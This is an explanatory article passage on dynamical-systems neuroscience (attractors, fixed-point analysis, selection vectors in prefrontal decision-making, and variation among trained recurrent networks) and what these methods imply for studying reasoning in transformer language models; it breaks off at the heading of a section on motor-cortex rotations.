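# What dynamical-systems neuroscience can teach the study of reasoning in language models

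## State spaces, attractors and the meaning of time in a transformer

Dynamical-systems neuroscience explains what a brain circuit computes by describing how the joint activity of its neurons changes over time. It treats this activity as a point moving through a space, where the point may come to rest, circle or slide along a curve. The approach became prominent from about 2010, as laboratories learned to record hundreds of neurons at once. Researchers now apply it to large language models, which generate text piece by piece and often write out long reasoning before they answer. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and a transformer has two kinds of time, neither of which works quite like time in a brain.

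### From tuning curves to trajectories

Physiologists long studied neurons one at a time. They recorded a cell's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it produces per second, and looked for the outside quantity that the rate followed. In motor cortex, the region that drives movement, they found many such quantities. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a review of that history, lists single-joint movement and force in monkeys and then, from the 1980s on, the direction, speed, trajectory and posture of the whole arm. Each of these is a tuning relation. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, another review, gives the general form:

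$$r(t) = f(m_1(t), m_2(t), \dots, m_n(t))$$

Here $r$ is the neural response and each $m$ is a movement parameter, such as muscle activity or the motion of the arm.

Many neurons in motor cortex fit this scheme badly. A cell's rate may depend on muscles, arm motion and time, in a mixture that differs between cells, so a list of tuned cells does not explain how the arm is moved. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* describes the two camps that resulted. The representational camp holds that neurons encode features of the movement, while the dynamical camp holds that each neuron's firing is a function of a population whose role is to control the muscles.

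Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, wrote the dynamical view as one equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), u(t))$$

The vector $x$ lists the firing rates of all the neurons, $u$ lists the inputs from outside the circuit, and $f$ is the rule set by the cells and their wiring. A tuning equation gives the current activity from the current movement, whereas this equation gives the *change* in activity from the current activity and inputs. A neuron's firing therefore need not represent anything in the world. It may just be part of an intermediate state that the population passes through before producing the right output.

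Vyas and colleagues introduce the vocabulary with a pendulum. Its state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. Both are necessary, because a photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing does not show which way it will go next. On a plot of position against velocity, each moment is a point in a *state space* and each swing is a path, or *trajectory*. A circuit of 100 neurons has a state space with 100 axes, one per neuron. Nobody can draw that, so researchers usually apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Vyas and colleagues report that ten to twenty such directions often capture about 95 per cent of the variance of 100 neurons, but they warn that a plot of the first two or three is only an aid to intuition. PCA also ignores the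 order of the data. It returns the same axes if the time points are shuffled, so a low-dimensional picture by itself is no evidence for any particular rule $f$.

### Two neurons, three behaviours

The main concepts already appear in a circuit of two neurons. Let each neuron lose activity at a rate equal to its own activity, and let each excite the other with strength $w$:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + w x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + w x_1$$

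Firing rates are measured from a baseline, so a negative value means firing below it. A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and $(0, 0)$ is a fixed point here for any $w$. The table shows how the circuit evolves from $(4, 0)$ for two values of $w$. It then shows the same for a different wiring, in which neuron 1 excites neuron 2, neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1, and self-excitation exactly cancels each neuron's decay.

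| Rule | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual excitation, w = 0.5 | (4, 0) | (1.66, 0.77) | (0.84, 0.64) | (0.28, 0.27) |
| Mutual excitation, w = 1 | (4, 0) | (2.27, 1.73) | (2.04, 1.96) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ | (4, 0) | (2.16, 3.37) | (−1.66, 3.64) | (−2.61, −3.03) |

The first circuit's activity decays to zero. In the second, the difference between the neurons' activities disappears, but their average stays at 2. The third circuit's activity moves around a circle of radius 4 and returns to its starting point after about 6.28 time units.

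All of this follows from the *Jacobian matrix*, a table of numbers in which row $i$, column $j$ gives the effect of a small change in neuron $j$ on the rate of change of neuron $i$. For mutual excitation it is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & w \\ w & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A state displaced along an *eigenvector* stays on the same line and only grows or shrinks, at a rate called the *eigenvalue*. In the direction $(1, 1)$, where both neurons rise together, the eigenvalue is $w - 1$. In the direction $(1, -1)$ it is $-w - 1$. With $w = 0.5$ the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, both negative, so every disturbance dies away and the fixed point is *stable*. With $w = 1$ they are 0 and −2, and a displacement along $(1, 1)$ neither grows nor shrinks. The rotating circuit has the imaginary eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. The imaginary part sets the speed of turning, and the real part, here zero, sets growth or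 decay. Restoring the decay changes the eigenvalues to $-1 \pm i$, and the state spirals into the origin.

For systems that move in discrete steps, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a magnitude below 1 (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, a displacement along its eigenvector neither grows nor shrinks, as happens with an eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time.

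Real circuits are not linear, but near a fixed point almost any smooth rule behaves approximately like its Jacobian there. Replacing the rule with that approximation is called *linearisation*. Vyas and colleagues illustrate its limits with a Duffing oscillator, a system with three fixed points, where the linear description works near each fixed point but fails between them. Another approach is to fit several linear rules, with a hidden switch that determines which one applies, which gives a *switching linear dynamical system*.

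Neuroscientists can't linearise the equations of a real brain circuit because nobody knows them, so they often train a *recurrent neural network* (RNN) as a stand-in. An RNN applies the same update to its state at every time step. Some researchers train it to reproduce recorded activity, and others train it only to perform the animal's task. Either way, they can inspect its update rule and use a computer to search for its fixed points.

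### Attractors and manifolds

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an *attractor* as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. In the first circuit above, it is a single point. A system with several point attractors can store a choice. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, use the simplest example, a one-bit memory whose output must match the sign of the last input pulse. Two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them can store the bit. The effect of a small pulse fades, while a large pulse moves the state across the boundary into the other basin.

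The second circuit has a *line attractor*, meaning that every state with $x_1 = x_2$ is a fixed point and states off the line flow to it. It can store a graded quantity, such as how far the eyes have turned. Khona and Fiete put the memory of a single neuron at roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, while circuits built this way hold a value for 1 to 100 seconds. To hold a value that long, the circuit's feedback must cancel decay almost exactly. With a time unit of 100 milliseconds and $w = 0.99$, the stored value in the two-neuron circuit fades over about 10 seconds. With $w = 1.01$, it grows until something else stops it.

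If the ends of the line are joined, it becomes a *ring attractor*, which suits a quantity such as compass direction that returns to its starting value. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that nearby states approach and then travel around. The rotating circuit in the table is not a limit cycle, because a state pushed outwards keeps circling at the new radius instead of returning to the old one.

A ring is an example of a *manifold*, a smooth shape that may curve but looks flat from close up. A *linear subspace* is a flat sheet through the origin. PCA can only fit flat sheets, so it can overcount the dimensions of a curved manifold. A ring has one dimension, but PCA needs at least two axes to capture it, and more if the ring bends out of its plane.

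Khona and Fiete show that a ring or line attractor corrects noise that pushes the state off it, but noise along it accumulates. A stored value therefore drifts, with a variance that grows with elapsed time and falls with the number of neurons. They also stress that finding activity on a low-dimensional surface does not establish that a circuit has an attractor. The animal's behaviour or the circuit's inputs may be low-dimensional, and a simple one-way projection from another region can confine activity to such a surface and remove disturbances without any feedback. They consider it essential to show that the same set of states persists across conditions, including after the input that could have produced it has gone.

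### How a transformer produces text

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier position and takes a weighted sum of the information from those positions. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each vector separately. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *What's the Magic Word?* that attention is where tokens exchange information.

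A layer adds its result to the vector it received and does not overwrite it. That is the reason, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, for the name *residual stream*, the running sum that passes through the whole stack. With $x^{(l)}$ for the vectors of all tokens after layer $l$, the update is

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + f_l(x^{(l)})$$

This has the form of a dynamical system, with depth in place of time. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats it as one and uses each layer's Jacobian as the local linear description.

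After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. If $s_n$ is the text after $n$ tokens, $z(s_n)$ the scores and $T$ a setting called *temperature*, then

$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(z(s_n)/T), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n, y_{n+1})$$

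A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens. In a *chain of thought*, the model uses this loop to write intermediate reasoning before its answer, and every sentence it writes becomes input for the sentences that follow.

A transformer's states can be ordered in two ways. *Depth time* runs from layer to layer within one pass, and *generation time* runs from token to token, or from sentence to sentence, as the text grows. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call the corresponding paths vertical and horizontal, respectively. Each step of generation time contains a complete run of depth time. A curve plotted from hidden vectors is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it follows.

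### Where the comparison with a circuit strains

An RNN applies the same rule at every step, so it makes sense to ask where its state ends up. In depth time, every layer has its own weights. A state that layer 12 leaves unchanged may change at layer 13, and the process stops after the last layer. Farid puts the usual number of layers between 6 and about 100 and concludes that attractors over depth need finite-time substitutes. A researcher can show that two nearby states move closer together between layers 10 and 20, but taking the limit of infinitely many layers would mean studying a different network, unless the model reuses its layers in a loop.

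Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the Jacobian of one layer is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $f_l$. If a layer adds nothing, every eigenvalue equals 1 and every displacement survives. Information therefore persists in a residual stream by default, without the finely tuned feedback that the two-neuron circuit needed to hold a value, so its persistence is not evidence of a learned line attractor. The magnitude of the hidden state also grows with depth in the arrangement most modern models use, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), so a path that moves steadily outwards through the layers may reflect little more than a growing sum.

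Some recent designs no longer obey the simple equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of Chinese open-weight models, replaces the single stream with several parallel ones:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams as they bypass the layer. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1, so mixing cannot amplify the state. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) concerns another departure, in which each part of a layer takes as input a learned mixture of outputs from anywhere below it. The current vector then no longer determines the next one, so the state has to include all the stored outputs.

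Treating each generated token as a time step is closer to an RNN, because the same weights apply at every step, but the state is the entire context. Bhargava and colleagues define the state space as the set of all token sequences of any length, and contrast this with ordinary differential equations, whose state has a fixed size. Because the context only grows, it never returns to an earlier state. As Farid points out, a model stuck repeating one sentence is in a loop only if we consider just its recent tokens.

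Many studies nonetheless follow only the newest token's hidden vector. Jaca and colleagues do so after defining the full state as a window of many tokens' vectors. Like the photograph of the pendulum, the newest vector alone doesn't determine what happens next. Two texts can produce nearly the same vector at one moment and different vectors later, because attention draws on different earlier passages in each. A crossing or sudden turn in the plotted path may therefore come from the part of the state that the plot omits.

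The feedback is also narrower than in a brain circuit. Attention in a given layer reads the representations of earlier tokens as they entered that layer, so information moves forward along the text and upward through the stack. It returns from the top of the stack to the bottom only through the chosen token. Some recent models are exceptions because they mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which replaces the growing store of past tokens with a recurrent state of fixed size. These linear-attention layers are much closer to an RNN.

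With temperature above zero, two runs from an identical prompt separate because the random draws differ, so the separation does not show whether the underlying rule amplifies small differences. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely token, makes the process deterministic in principle. In practice, rounding errors and the way a graphics processor groups its work can still change the output. Jaca and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect, and the DeepSeek team wrote special software to remove it.

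Transformers are much easier to record from and manipulate than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every unit without noise for as many inputs as they like, read all the connection weights, set any unit to any value, and give the identical network to another laboratory. Neuroscientists sample a fraction of the cells in an animal nobody else can record from again, and they usually do not know $u$, the input arriving from the rest of the brain. Versteeg and colleagues show that if a fitted model has to infer the inputs as well as the rule, it can reproduce the recorded activity from made-up inputs and have no internal dynamics. Even with known inputs, a model that reproduces the activity almost perfectly does not necessarily have the right rule, and models with spurious extra features often reproduce the data better than models without them.

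Lindsay (2022) argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that there is little empirical evidence that systems neuroscience's standard tools find what they are supposed to find, and proposed testing them on artificial networks. Anyone who claims that a biological or artificial network computes through its dynamics therefore has to answer three questions.

- What did the researchers measure? The answer includes which units they recorded, in which kind of time, and how much of the state they left out.
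- What simpler process would look the same? Low-dimensional input or a growing sum can imitate a mechanism. One check is to repeat the analysis on *surrogate data*, artificial data that keep simple properties of the original, such as smoothness, but lack the structure in question.
- What happened under intervention? In a *perturbation test* the experimenter pushes the state and checks whether it then moves as the proposed mechanism predicts.

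Intervening on a model can show that an impression based on measurement alone is wrong. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams and found that the activity of some streams looked very similar. They then set streams 1 and 3 to zero together and restored one at a time. Restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage to the model's predictions, and restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent.

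## Context-dependent decisions in prefrontal cortex

An animal often has to use one part of what it sees and ignore the rest, and the part that matters can change from one minute to the next. Prefrontal cortex contributes to this flexibility. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied this flexibility in monkeys in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013). They recorded a population of neurons, plotted the trajectories of its activity, trained an RNN on the monkeys' task and linearised the RNN around its fixed points. Later studies have tested most steps of their argument, including the inference from the RNN to the brain.

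### Two judgements about the same dots

Two macaque monkeys, A and F, watched a patch of moving red and green dots. On each trial, the dots tended to move in one of two directions, and one colour outnumbered the other. The monkey earned a reward by looking at the target that matched the main direction of movement in the motion context, or the main colour in the colour context. The mark on which it fixed its gaze showed which context applied. The strengths of the two features varied at random from trial to trial, so the same picture could require opposite answers in the two contexts. Over 163,187 trials, monkey A's choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

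According to the *early selection* hypothesis, sensory areas filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, where a decision circuit adds up whatever arrives. Mante and colleagues tested this by recording in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They collected 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which combines the spikes of several neighbouring cells. Because most of these units came from different sessions, each point in the resulting state space combines averages from many days rather than showing a brain's activity at one moment.

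Single cells responded to mixtures of choice, context, motion and colour. To separate these variables, the researchers kept the twelve leading principal components of the population's activity and used linear regression to find one axis for each variable. Position along the choice axis shows how far the decision has progressed, and position along the motion or colour axis shows the current strength of that evidence.

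During a trial the state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also curved away from that axis, along the motion and colour axes, by an amount that depended on the strength of the evidence. It curved about as much when the feature was irrelevant as when it was relevant. Early selection can't easily explain why strong motion in the colour context pushed the state further along the motion axis than medium motion did in the motion context, although the strong motion had almost no effect on choices and the medium motion had a large one.

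The input and choice axes kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, while the trajectories as a whole shifted to another part of state space. The recordings therefore also did not support the idea that context rotates one of these axes until only relevant evidence points towards a choice. Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early selection of colour in monkey F, because its colour signal closely resembled its choice signal.

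### How to find the fixed points of a trained network

Mante and colleagues had rejected the existing explanations, so they trained an RNN on the task to look for a new one. The network received a noisy motion input, a noisy colour input and a constant signal for the context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. Training specified the correct answer but not how to reach it. The network's trajectories reproduced the main features of the monkeys' trajectories, including the strong response to irrelevant evidence. However, the monkeys' motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's did not.

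To find out how the network solved the task, they used a method that Sussillo and Barak (2012) developed in *Opening the Black Box*.

1. Hold the input constant. For the decision network this means leaving the context signal on and setting motion and colour to zero. A fixed point found this way exists only for that input.
2. Define a function that measures how fast the state moves. For an update in discrete steps, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, it is
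$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x) - x|^2$$
For a rule in continuous time, $dx/dt = F(x)$, which is the form Sussillo and Barak use, it is $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$. In both cases $q$ is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
3. Start from many states that the network visits during the task, and let an optimisation program change each of them until $q$ stops falling.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point found, and then its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

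Running the network would reveal only its stable fixed points, because the state moves away from the others. Minimising $q$ also finds *saddle points*, which attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. Sometimes the search ends where $q$ is small but not zero. Such a *slow point* can be treated as a fixed point if the drift there is negligible over the duration of the task. For example, a state that would take minutes to drift away is effectively fixed during the 750 milliseconds that the dots were on the screen.

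Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits, a larger version of the one-bit memory described earlier. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether a saddle controlled the switch between two memories, they gradually increased the size of an input pulse. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle and eventually crossed into the other memory's basin.

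In the decision network, Mante and colleagues found two rows of fixed points, one for each context. At every point in a row, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the others were strongly negative, so each row formed an approximate line attractor along the choice axis. A stable fixed point at each end represented a completed choice. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line, and the eigenvectors explained why irrelevant evidence did not.

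### A line attractor with a selection vector

A matrix $M$ with an eigenvalue of zero has a *right eigenvector* $r$, which satisfies $Mr = 0$, and a *left eigenvector* $s$, which satisfies $s^{\mathsf T}M = 0$. At a line attractor, $r$ points along the line. Mante and colleagues call $s$ the *selection vector* because it determines how far an input ultimately moves the state along the line.

To see why, let the state obey $dx/dt = Mx$ after a brief input. Then

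$$\frac{d}{dt}(s \cdot x) = s^{\mathsf T} M x = 0$$

so $s \cdot x$ stays constant while everything else decays. If $s$ is scaled so that $s \cdot r = 1$, then $s \cdot x$ equals the position along the line once the state has returned to it. An input pulse $i$ therefore produces a lasting movement of $s \cdot i$, whatever its immediate effect along the line.

Two variables are enough to show the mechanism. Let $x_1$ be the position along the choice axis and $x_2$ the activity off that axis, with positive $x_1$ meaning a choice to the right. Context changes the sign of one connection:

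$$M_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues 0 and −1 and the same line attractor, $r = (1, 0)$. The selection vector is $(1, 1)$ in the motion context and $(1, -1)$ in the colour context. In this example, a pulse of rightward motion evidence adds $(1, 1)$ to the state, and a pulse of rightward colour evidence adds $(1, -1)$. The table shows the state after each pulse, starting from the origin.

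| Context | Pulse | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1) | (1.63, 0.37) | (1.95, 0.05) | (2, 0) |
| Motion | Colour | (1, −1) | (0.37, −0.37) | (0.05, −0.05) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Motion | (1, 1) | (0.37, 0.37) | (0.05, 0.05) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Colour | (1, −1) | (1.63, −0.37) | (1.95, −0.05) | (2, 0) |

Every pulse initially moves the state by 1 along the choice axis. The recurrent dynamics then double the effect of relevant pulses and cancel the effect of irrelevant ones. Because the system is linear, the effects of successive pulses add up. After three rightward motion pulses and five leftward colour pulses, $x_1$ settles at 6 in the motion context and at −10 in the colour context, so the circuit makes opposite choices even though all the same pulses entered it in both contexts.

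The symmetric two-neuron circuit in the previous section could not implement this mechanism, which requires connections that are stronger in one direction than in the other. In a symmetric matrix, the left and right eigenvectors coincide, so an input's immediate effect on the network's position along the line is also its lasting effect.

The trained network has the same weights in both contexts, so it can't switch matrices as the example does. Driscoll, Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *Computation through Cortical Dynamics*, explain how a constant input can have the same effect. The input moves each unit to a different point on its response curve, where the slope is different. Since the Jacobian depends on those slopes, the same weights produce different local dynamics.

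### From the network to the brain

Mante and colleagues showed that a trained network can solve the task with a context-dependent selection vector and produce trajectories like those recorded from the monkeys. Driscoll and colleagues warned that such a network shows only one possible solution and does not prove that the brain uses it. This warning matters because other solutions fit the recordings equally well.

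Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out what those solutions are. They assumed a line attractor with the same direction in both contexts. The lasting effect of a pulse is then $s \cdot i$, and solving the task requires this number to be larger when the evidence is relevant. The difference between contexts splits into three parts:

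$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_{\perp} + \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i_{\parallel} + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$$

A bar means the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ means the difference between them. The symbols $\perp$ and $\parallel$ mark changes in the input at right angles to the line and along it. A network may use any mixture of the three parts. The two-variable example gives a pure case of each, and all three cases produce the same final result.

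| What context changes | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | Pulse, relevant / irrelevant | Immediate difference in x₁ | Final difference in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input at right angles to the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Input along the line | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | (1, 1) / (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The distinction bears on where in the brain context has its effect. If context changes the selection vector, it acts on the dynamics of the decision circuit, whereas a change to the input could happen in a sensory area or between that area and the circuit.

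Pagan and colleagues also found that the original analysis could not have detected a change of input between contexts. An RNN unit has an activation $x_j$, the sum of what it receives, and a firing rate $r_j = h(x_j)$, where $h$ is its response curve. Mante and colleagues linearised the dynamics using the activations as coordinates. In those coordinates, an external input enters through fixed weights, so it has the same direction in every context. If the firing rates are the coordinates instead, the slope of $h$ multiplies each unit's input, and context can change that slope. Two descriptions of the same network can therefore differ in how much of the effect of context they attribute to the input and how much to the recurrent dynamics.

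Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 RNNs and found, using firing rates, that most still relied mainly on a change of selection vector. This supports the earlier conclusion about trained networks. But they then constructed networks with other mixtures, covering the whole range of solutions, and these also performed the task and produced trajectories qualitatively similar to the recordings. Averaging activity over whole trials conceals the differences between these solutions.

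To expose it, they designed a task for rats in which evidence came in brief pulses at known times. For 1.3 seconds a rat heard clicks from the left or right, each high or low in pitch. In one context it had to turn towards the side with more clicks, and in the other the more frequent pitch determined the correct side. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and measured, moment by moment, how a click's effect on the choice axis differed between contexts. If context changes the input along the line, the difference appears immediately, whereas with either of the other mechanisms it grows from zero.

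All the rats performed well, but the neural difference between contexts appeared quickly in some and slowly in others, and a single rat could treat location and pitch differently. The theory predicted that this variation would affect behaviour. In a rat with a slow mechanism, a click just before the decision has too little time to be amplified or cancelled, so context should change the influence of late clicks less than that of early ones. In a rat with a fast mechanism, timing should hardly matter. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect from clicks in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural effect from clicks in the second half. The two measures had a correlation of −0.73. The theory predicted a negative correlation because a neural difference that rises after a click implies a behavioural difference that falls towards the end of the trial.

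Seven animals are a small sample, but measurement noise is unlikely to explain the result, because it would not link brain and behaviour across separate clicks. The rat data still cannot establish whether context alters the decision circuit or the input that reaches it. As the table shows, a change of selection vector and a change of input at right angles to the line have the same time course.

The monkey data are similarly ambiguous. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear dynamical models directly to prefrontal responses. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as one in which context subtly changed the inputs.

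### Is the irrelevant evidence suppressed after all?

A different challenge concerns the finding that started the argument, the strong prefrontal response to irrelevant evidence. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used another statistical method and also found that prefrontal activity carried both relevant and irrelevant information. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, agree that the information is there but argue that regression picks out a representation that has little to do with the choice.

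They replaced regression with a *latent circuit*, a small network that must reproduce the recorded activity and also perform the task. If $y$ is the activity of all the neurons and $x$ that of the small circuit, the model is

$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u)$$

The matrix $Q$ spreads each node's activity over many neurons, and $w_{\text{rec}}$ contains the connections between nodes. There are eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Regression finds a direction for each variable separately, whereas in this model the variables have to interact to produce the right answer.

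Langdon and Engel first fitted the model to a trained RNN of 50 units, and it explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature, much as older, hand-built models had proposed. The fit used only the activity, so the RNN's weights provided an independent check. Projected onto the directions in $Q$, these weights resembled the connections of the small circuit, with a correlation of 0.89.

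Langdon and Engel then tested the latent circuit by perturbing the RNN. The circuit predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes would make choices sensitive to colour in the motion context. They translated this change into a pattern of changes across the RNN's weights, and the RNN made the predicted errors. They also trained a linear decoder to recover the motion signal from the RNN's activity. Along the decoder's axis, the network represented motion as strongly in the colour context as in the motion context. Pushing the state along this axis hardly affected choices, but an equally large push along the latent circuit's motion axis clearly shifted them.

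The two-variable example shows how information can be present without having an effect. In the colour context, a displacement along $(1, 1)$ is easy to observe but has no lasting influence on the choice, because the selection vector is at right angles to it. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their RNNs and regard them as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. The two accounts are compatible for these networks, since the selection vector account describes how the state moves near a fixed point and the circuit account describes connections that could produce that motion.

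The evidence is weaker for the monkeys. Langdon and Engel applied their model to the recordings of Mante and colleagues and found axes along which the irrelevant signals were significantly suppressed. When they removed the connections between the model's nodes, they found little suppression, as earlier regression analyses had. On trials where motion and colour favoured opposite choices, suppression was weaker when the monkey made a mistake, which suggests that these axes matter for behaviour. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody perturbed the monkeys' neurons along these axes. The axes together accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in monkey A and 7 per cent in monkey F. The model also assumes eight nodes with assigned roles. A comparison with shuffled data showed that the neural responses constrained the inferred connections, but not that a circuit of this form is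 the right description. Recording only some of the neurons can also cause errors in an inferred mechanism.

### How many solutions training finds

If every network trained on a task arrived at the same solution, the solution might seem to follow from the task itself, and a brain that performs the task would probably share it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 RNNs on each of three tasks: a three-bit memory, producing a wave at a requested frequency, and context-dependent integration. The networks differed in architecture, response curve, size, random starting weights and strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

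They compared the networks in two ways. The first measured geometric similarity, or how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. Networks clustered by architecture and response curve, and an untrained network could resemble a trained one of its own type more than two trained networks of different types resembled each other. High geometric similarity may therefore reflect how networks are built rather than what they compute.

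The other comparison was of how the fixed points were arranged. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph of each network, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The networks that produced waves each had a fixed point in the middle of every oscillation, where the imaginary part of an eigenvalue closely matched the requested frequency. The researchers conclude that such features often appear universal. However, part of the agreement in the memory task comes from their procedure, because they discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10 per cent of the networks.

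Other studies have found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached similar performance with qualitatively different dynamics. In a task of measuring and then reproducing a time interval, one network followed the same path in both phases, while others used different algorithms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of units that produced the slowest rhythm stayed largely separate in every training run, but the sharing of units among faster rhythms varied, as did the mechanism for switching. Biologists call the ability of structurally different systems to perform the same function *degeneracy*.

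Langdon and Engel trained 200 RNNs on the two-context task and found three clusters of latent circuits, all of which suppressed irrelevant evidence. Mante and colleagues had already found that training conditions affect a network's dynamics. When they trained a network only on strong stimuli and without internal noise, it developed a saddle point between two choices instead of a line attractor, because the task didn't require accumulating evidence for long, but it still selected its inputs in the same way.

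Agreement between networks can be misleading, and the clearest evidence is in Qian and Pehlevan (2025), *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 40 ordinary RNNs to report the running sum of the relevant input, and all 40 developed line attractors. They then trained another network with an added penalty that grew when its activity could predict an ordinary network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that directly produced the output. The penalised network learned the task with oscillating activity. It had unstable fixed points but no line of slow points to hold the sum, and the contexts differed in the shape of their trajectories, not their location. In some difficult conditions outside the training range, such alternative networks performed better than ordinary ones.

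So the task does not require the line attractor. Ordinary training favours it, and training again from different starting weights produces the same bias. This also explains why the 1,000 networks of Pagan and colleagues clustered near one corner of the space of possible solutions while their rats did not. Agreement among trained networks supports a conclusion about a brain only to the extent that evolution and learning share the training algorithm's biases, and nobody has shown that they do.

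### What carries over to language models

Fixed-point analysis requires an update rule that stays the same at every step and an input that can be held constant. RNNs trained on text meet both conditions. A standard transformer does not meet them across either layers or tokens, because its weights differ between layers and its context grows with every token. Minimising $q_l(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|f_l(x)|^2$ for layer $l$ would find only states that this one layer barely changes.

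The idea behind the selection vector is less restrictive. Suppose a small displacement $v$ enters the residual stream before layer $l$, and a direction $w$ after the last layer $L$ favours one answer over another. To a linear approximation, the effect on the answer is

$$w^{\mathsf T} J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_l\, v$$

where each $J$ is the Jacobian of one layer's whole update. The product $w^{\mathsf T} J_L \cdots J_l$ does the work of a selection vector, although it applies only near the particular text for which someone computes it. A displacement may point towards an answer and be cancelled by later layers, or point elsewhere and be turned into an answer.

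Inferring a mechanism also remains difficult. A language model and an RNN could give the same answers and have similar activity trajectories while selecting information in different ways, as the networks engineered by Pagan and colleagues did. A decoder that recovers a fact from the residual stream shows that the information is present, but the information may not affect the model's output. In Langdon and Engel's RNN, the decoder axis was accurate, but activity along it had almost no influence on behaviour. Brief inputs at known times and perturbations of activity along a chosen direction distinguished mechanisms that averaged trajectories could not, and both are easier to apply to a language model than to a rat.

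## Rotating activity in motor cortex and the dispute over what it shows

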